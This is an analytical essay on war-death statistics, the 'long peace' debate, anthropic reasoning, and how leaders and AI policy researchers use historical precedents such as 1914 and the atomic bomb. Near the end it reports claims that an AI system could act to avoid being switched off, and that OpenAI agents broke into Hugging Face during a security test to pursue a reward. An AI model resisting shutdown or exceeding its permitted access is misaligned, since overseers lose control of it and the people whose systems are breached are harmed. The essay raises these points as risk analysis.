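*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) covers 565 conflicts from AD 1 to 2015 that each killed more than 3,000 people, including civilians. It also counts killings by dictatorships such as Stalin's and Mao's. For the 331 conflicts with more than 25,000 deaths, the results imply that *a* is about 0.67, so each tenfold rise in the minimum death toll leaves roughly a fifth of the wars.

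Many of these tolls are very uncertain. Cirillo and Taleb's estimates for the An Lushan revolt run from 8 to 36 million. They therefore drew random values between the lowest and highest estimates for each conflict, and the result hardly changed. They also removed up to a tenth of the large conflicts at random, 100,000 times over. In more than 99 per cent of these trials, the tail was still heavy enough to make the average infinite.

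No war can kill more people than are alive, so Cirillo and Taleb stretched the scale of death tolls to put that limit at infinity. They fitted a curve to the stretched data and then converted the results back. Among conflicts that killed at least 145,000 people, with deaths scaled to the world population of 2015, the recorded average was 17.7 million deaths, while the fitted curve gave 36.9 million. They call the larger figure the "shadow mean" because it allows for wars bigger than any so far.

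Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist, used a smaller and more reliable dataset, first in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018) and then in the 2019 chapter. The dataset covers the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. It counts only battle deaths, so it leaves out the Holocaust and records 16.6 million deaths for the Second World War. For wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, his estimate of *a* is about 0.53. He calculates a 43 per cent chance per century of at least one war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War, if wars keep starting at the historical rate of one every 1.91 years and their sizes keep following the historical pattern.

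Both studies imply that the death toll of the Second World War is a poor upper limit on how deadly a war can be. If another war killed at least as many people, the chance that it would kill at least ten times as many as the Second World War (about 700 million) is about 22 per cent on Cirillo and Taleb's estimate and 30 per cent on Clauset's.

These percentages come from extending a curve far beyond the data. By Clauset's figures, a war ten times as deadly as the Second World War would cause 166 million battle deaths, but the world's armed forces now have fewer than 30 million members. Governments would have to conscript people on an unprecedented scale, and we cannot infer from the sizes of nineteenth-century wars whether they could.

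Past wars provide even less evidence about extinction. The most lethal conflict in Cirillo and Taleb's data, China's Three Kingdoms period, killed 19 per cent of humanity by their estimate, which comes from very old and doubtful records. On their fitted curve, about one in 23 wars that killed as large a share of humanity as the Second World War would kill at least 99 per cent of it. That figure depends on the shape of the curve they chose, since no war in the data killed close to that share. The curve also gives a war that kills everyone a probability of zero, because they placed that outcome infinitely far away. They warn that people now have the technology to annihilate everyone, which is a fact about weapons rather than a statistical finding.

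### Whether the years since 1945 show a change

No war since 1945 has been as deadly as the World Wars, and Pinker and others see this "long peace" as a real change. Cirillo and Taleb reply that the period is too short to prove that. In their data, conflicts that killed at least 5 million people began 93 years apart on average. If such conflicts occur at random at that rate, there is a slightly better than even chance of going 60 years without one. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Taleb repeats the argument and says that people underestimate the risk when they rely on yearly changes in the average.

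Clauset tested the same idea by simulation. He kept the dates on which the 95 wars began but gave each war a size drawn at random from the whole record. In the actual history, ten large wars (those in the top quarter by battle deaths) began between 1914 and 1939, but only five between 1940 and 2003. Yet 62 per cent of the simulated histories contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. He estimated that the long peace would have to continue for about another century before statisticians could distinguish it from luck.

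*Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) also found no evidence of a decline between 1816 and 2007 when it used the absolute sizes of wars. Dividing each war's deaths by world population usually produces a decline, but Clauset objects that this step assumes doubling the population of Canada would make a war in Yemen proportionally more violent. This objection is separate from the moral one against Pinker's adjusted ranking.

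The other side has good arguments too. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019) reports that Michael Spagat and Pinker objected to concluding that nothing changed without directly comparing the periods before and after the Second World War. Spagat and Stijn van Weezel made that comparison and found a change for some definitions of a large war. Clauset also admits that 95 wars are too few for a powerful test. If even another hundred years of peace would be barely detectable, his failure to find a change is weak evidence that there was none.

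The record of past wars is compatible with nuclear deterrence and trade having made large wars much rarer, but also with nothing having changed. Nuclear weapons might also have made great-power wars both rarer and far deadlier, which we cannot tell from battle deaths before 1945.

### What survival proves

A war that killed everyone would never appear in a dataset, because nobody would be left to compile one. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom argued that this makes history look safer than it was. If 1,000 planets like Earth each had a 90 per cent chance of losing its whole population in its first nuclear century, about 100 would survive, and historians on each of those would find no extinction in their records. They would find the same if the risk had been 1 per cent, so on this argument they could not tell from a clean record which risk they had faced.

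*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), by the philosopher Teruji Thomas, rejects the supposed bias. Of 1,000 planets facing a catastrophe that would leave no survivors, about 100 would still have historians if the risk were 90 per cent, and about 990 if it were 1 per cent. If somebody who thought the two risks equally likely then finds that their planet has survived, they should think the lower risk about ten times as likely as the higher one. The philosopher John Leslie gave the example of a prisoner who is still alive after fifty marksmen have fired at him. The prisoner could never have observed his own death, but he would be foolish not to suspect that they missed on purpose.

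The critics have the stronger case, but survival is still weak evidence about the risks that people actually dispute. Humanity has survived 81 years since the first atomic bomb. If the risk of extinction had been 5 per cent a year, the chance of lasting this long would have been under 2 per cent, so survival is strong evidence against a risk that high. The chance would have been 92 per cent with a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, and 99 per cent with a risk of 0.01 per cent. Survival therefore hardly helps us choose between these two lower risks, even though they amount to about 10 per cent and 1 per cent a century.

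The argument about missing observers also applies only to disasters that leave no survivors. A war that killed half of humanity would have left many survivors to record it. The absence of such a war from Cirillo and Taleb's two thousand years of data is therefore evidence that such wars are rare, at least with the weapons of the time.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think that the absence of nuclear war has made states complacent. They write that deterrence is almost certain, statistically, to fail in the long run. This follows if the yearly risk never falls. At a constant 1 per cent a year, the chance of failure is 63 per cent in a century and over 99.9 per cent in a thousand years. But if the risk started at 1 per cent and fell by a fiftieth each year, the chance of deterrence ever failing would be only about 40 per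 cent. Complacency is still a mistake, because the risk does not shrink by itself.

### How leaders choose their precedents

Statistics about hundreds of wars are little help to a president deciding how to respond to a particular one. Clauset accepts that human agency plays "a critical role" in individual wars, though he thinks the international system limits its effect in the long run (quoted in University of Colorado Boulder, 2018). Leaders in a crisis usually turn to a single precedent instead of statistics.

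In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught the uses of history at Harvard, found that officials often seized on the first precedent that came to mind. When North Korea invaded the South in 1950, Harry Truman thought of Manchuria, Ethiopia and Austria, which other countries had failed to defend in the 1930s. In 1976 an American soldier died of an influenza virus that seemed related to the 1918 pandemic virus. President Gerald Ford's government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came, and stopped after reports that the vaccine had paralysed some of them.

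Neustadt and May recommended separating what is known from what is unclear or presumed, and then listing the similarities and differences between the past case and the present one. They also recommended a question from Russell Alexander, a professor of public health, who had asked what new evidence would make the government change its mind about the influenza plan. The memory of 1918 was a good reason to prepare, but officials treated it as a forecast. The government could have made the vaccine and stored it until the virus spread.

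In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong asked whether such comparisons influence leaders' decisions or only help leaders justify them. He studied Lyndon Johnson's choices about Vietnam in 1965. Johnson's advisers compared Vietnam with Munich, where Britain and France gave in to Hitler in 1938, and with Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces defeated the French in 1954. Khong found that the comparison with the Korean War had the most influence. It suggested that the United States could save South Vietnam by fighting, but that escalating too far would bring China into the war, as it had in 1950.

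That second lesson is Khong's best evidence. The Munich analogy could have justified almost any intervention, but the Korean one helps explain why Johnson chose gradual bombing and limited ground forces over harsher plans. George Ball, a senior diplomat, pointed out that South Korea had a stable government and United Nations support during its war, and that it faced an open invasion rather than an insurgency. His colleagues kept using the comparison anyway. Khong concluded that people tend to pick analogies for their surface similarities and then discount evidence that doesn't fit.

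### 1914 and the Cuban missile crisis

The best-known success for a historical analogy came during the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. Earlier that year John F. Kennedy had read Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August*, a history of the first month of the First World War, and urged his aides and senior officers to read it. He thought Europe's leaders had stumbled into war through misjudgement, pride and rigid military plans. According to his brother Robert's memoir, *Thirteen Days*, he said during the crisis that he did not want anybody to write a similar book called *The Missiles of October*.

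Kennedy's actions fit the lesson. He chose a naval blockade over an air strike on the Soviet missiles in Cuba, which gave Nikita Khrushchev time to think. When a missile crew shot down an American plane, Kennedy held off retaliating. He also secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Later discoveries support his fear of accidents. American ships had dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo.

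The history he relied on was less certain. In 1961 the German historian Fritz Fischer had argued that Germany's leaders knowingly risked a European war in 1914 because they hoped to gain from it. If Fischer was right, a firmer warning from Britain might have prevented the war. Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) spreads the responsibility among several governments, and historians still haven't settled the question.

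The lessons of the two World Wars seem to conflict. As the political scientist Robert Jervis explained in 1976, people who think of 1914 worry that threats will frighten an opponent into war, while people who think of the 1930s worry that concessions will embolden an opponent. Neither precedent shows which kind of opponent a government is facing, so Kennedy had to judge from other evidence that Khrushchev wanted a way out of the Cuban missile crisis.

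In a 2023 interview with The Economist, Henry Kissinger compared the situation between the United States and China to the one before the First World War. He said that neither side had much room to make concessions and that any disturbance could be catastrophic. Because AI was progressing so fast, he thought they had only five to ten years to find a way of living together. In *Destined for War* (2017), the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison counts 16 cases in which a rising power threatened a ruling one, 12 of which ended in war. Rendall and colleagues quote him as calling AI central to "the fiercest Thucydidean rivalry history has ever seen". The term refers to Thucydides, the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of Athens.

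Allison's count of 12 wars in 16 cases does not establish a 75 per cent probability of war, because he chose the cases himself and both cases after 1945 ended without war. Nuclear weapons are the obvious difference, since no sane leader expects to win a full nuclear exchange, whereas many leaders in 1914 could imagine winning.

Two features of 1914 do bear on an AI race. German generals feared that Russia's growing army would soon make a war unwinnable, which gave them a reason to fight early. Their plan also required them to attack France before Russia could fully mobilise, so diplomats had only days. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state that expected its rival to gain a decisive lead through AI might likewise attack first, and that AI in weapons systems could leave leaders with less time to decide. Governments can count planes and missiles, but they cannot easily measure AI, so both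 sides might believe that they would win.

They also give reasons for doubt. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as science fiction until it exists. It is also hard to imagine the United States or China starting a war against a nuclear power over seemingly harmless computing. The comparison with 1914 is therefore a good reason to keep communications open and avoid plans that require a quick attack, but we can't use it to judge how likely a war is, let alone whether anyone would survive it.

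### The atomic bomb as a precedent for AI

AI policy researchers have drawn more on the atomic bomb. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that try to learn from it. These works deal with the first years of a dangerous technology, rivalry between states, international agreements and domestic safety rules.

Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction, tried to persuade colleagues to keep fission research secret, with little clear success. Soviet spies later obtained secrets from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Toby Ord infers that AI developers cannot count on secrecy to give them a long lead in which to work on safety. By one account in Hatz's review, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, because it thought the plan would preserve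 America's lead. A Chinese government might see a similar American plan for AI the same way.

Hatz argues that comparing AI to nuclear weapons is useful even though they are very different. The comparison provides theories of deterrence and arms control and warnings about approaches that failed, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Hatz adds that finding out why a nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself useful.

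This is mostly persuasive, but a warning needs more similarity than Hatz suggests. We can learn about AI from the failure of the Baruch Plan only if the cause of that failure, a rival's fear of permanent inferiority, is present again. A precedent that makes a bold proposal respectable is not evidence that the proposal would work. Hatz does report that the method has a basic limit, because there was only one early nuclear age and nobody can rerun it to see what different decisions would have led to.

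### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) draws the most detailed comparison with nuclear deterrence. Under mutual assured destruction, neither superpower attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. The paper proposes a counterpart for AI, "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which a state that raced for superintelligence to dominate others would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might begin by spying and corrupting the software, then attack the power supply, and finally bomb the data centres.

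*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the threat of sabotage already deters states from racing to build superintelligence. According to the paper, an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence would be visible to satellites and open to attack, and China would not wait for it to succeed. The paper recommends that governments agree on the steps of escalation in advance, put large data centres far from cities and let rivals inspect them.

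The proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. Nuclear deterrence is meant to stop a government from using weapons it already has, and a missile attack is easy to detect. Hendrycks and colleagues want to stop a government from developing a dangerous technology, so its rivals have to agree on which projects are dangerous and notice them in time. The penalty is also much smaller, since sabotage may only delay a project.

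The record of attempts to stop other countries from getting the bomb is a closer precedent, and it is discouraging. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not do so, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Attackers have mostly targeted countries without nuclear weapons, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Sabotage with the computer worm Stuxnet delayed Iran's enrichment programme but did not end it.

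Hendrycks and colleagues also use the atomic bomb as a standard for acceptable risk. Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, reportedly accepted a chance of at most three in a million that the first test would ignite the atmosphere, a figure from an interview he gave the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959. With 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that limit equals about 7,000 expected deaths. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race would accept a double-digit percentage risk. A 10 per cent chance of killing everyone alive today equals 830 million expected deaths, or about 12 times the death toll of the Second World War.

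### Private developers and copyable software

Several differences affect what anyone can infer from the bomb:

| | Atomic bomb | Advanced AI | What the difference changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Government projects | Mostly private companies | Treaties between states also need domestic law |
| Main physical input | Uranium and plutonium | Advanced chips | Both are controllable, but chips give off no radiation |
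| Copies | Each bomb needs new material | Anyone with a trained model's files can copy them | One leak can undo controls on materials |
| Use | A weapon | Thousands of ordinary tasks | Inspectors must tell harmless work from dangerous work |
| Shared view of the danger | Hiroshima | Experts still disagree | Governments have less reason to agree on limits |

The row on copying matters most for proposals to treat chips like enriched uranium. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend tracking every advanced chip, which could make it harder for a terrorist group to train a powerful model. Tracking would do less to stop a group that stole a finished model, though the group would still need chips to run it on a large scale. They therefore also want better security for model files.

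Nuclear weapons can explode by accident, but Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI system could also adopt a strategy to avoid being switched off. They cite reports on OpenAI's agents, which broke into the company Hugging Face during a security test in July 2026, as evidence that AI systems can knowingly break rules in pursuit of a reward. They argue that the winner of an AI race between two countries might be neither of them. The nuclear arms race is no guide to how likely that is.

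They also doubt that China is racing. They see little of the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons, and they note that the United States has relaxed some limits on selling advanced chips to China. But they warn that American talk of a race could start one. Such talk is common. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in August 2026 that it was important to speed up American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals". The next month President Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

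The Manhattan Project is an odd precedent for an AI race. The United States built the atomic bomb first, in 1945, but its monopoly lasted only four years. Supporters of an AI race can reply that software able to improve itself might turn a short lead into a permanent one, which the bomb could not do. They may be right, but relying on that difference weakens the support they can draw from the Manhattan Project.

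Heads of AI laboratories have used the nuclear precedent to argue for control as well as for speed. In 2023 Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI suggested an international body to oversee AI, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Many of the works Hatz reviewed express doubt that such a body could monitor software that changes so quickly, and point out that the agency has had trouble enforcing its own rules.

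Rendall and colleagues prefer a smaller precedent. During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because the United States was safer if Soviet weapons had them too. Similarly, neither China nor the United States gains if the other loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about safety. Sharing may be harder this time, because a method that makes an AI system reliably follow instructions could also make it a better weapon, whereas a lock on a warhead does not make the warhead more powerful.
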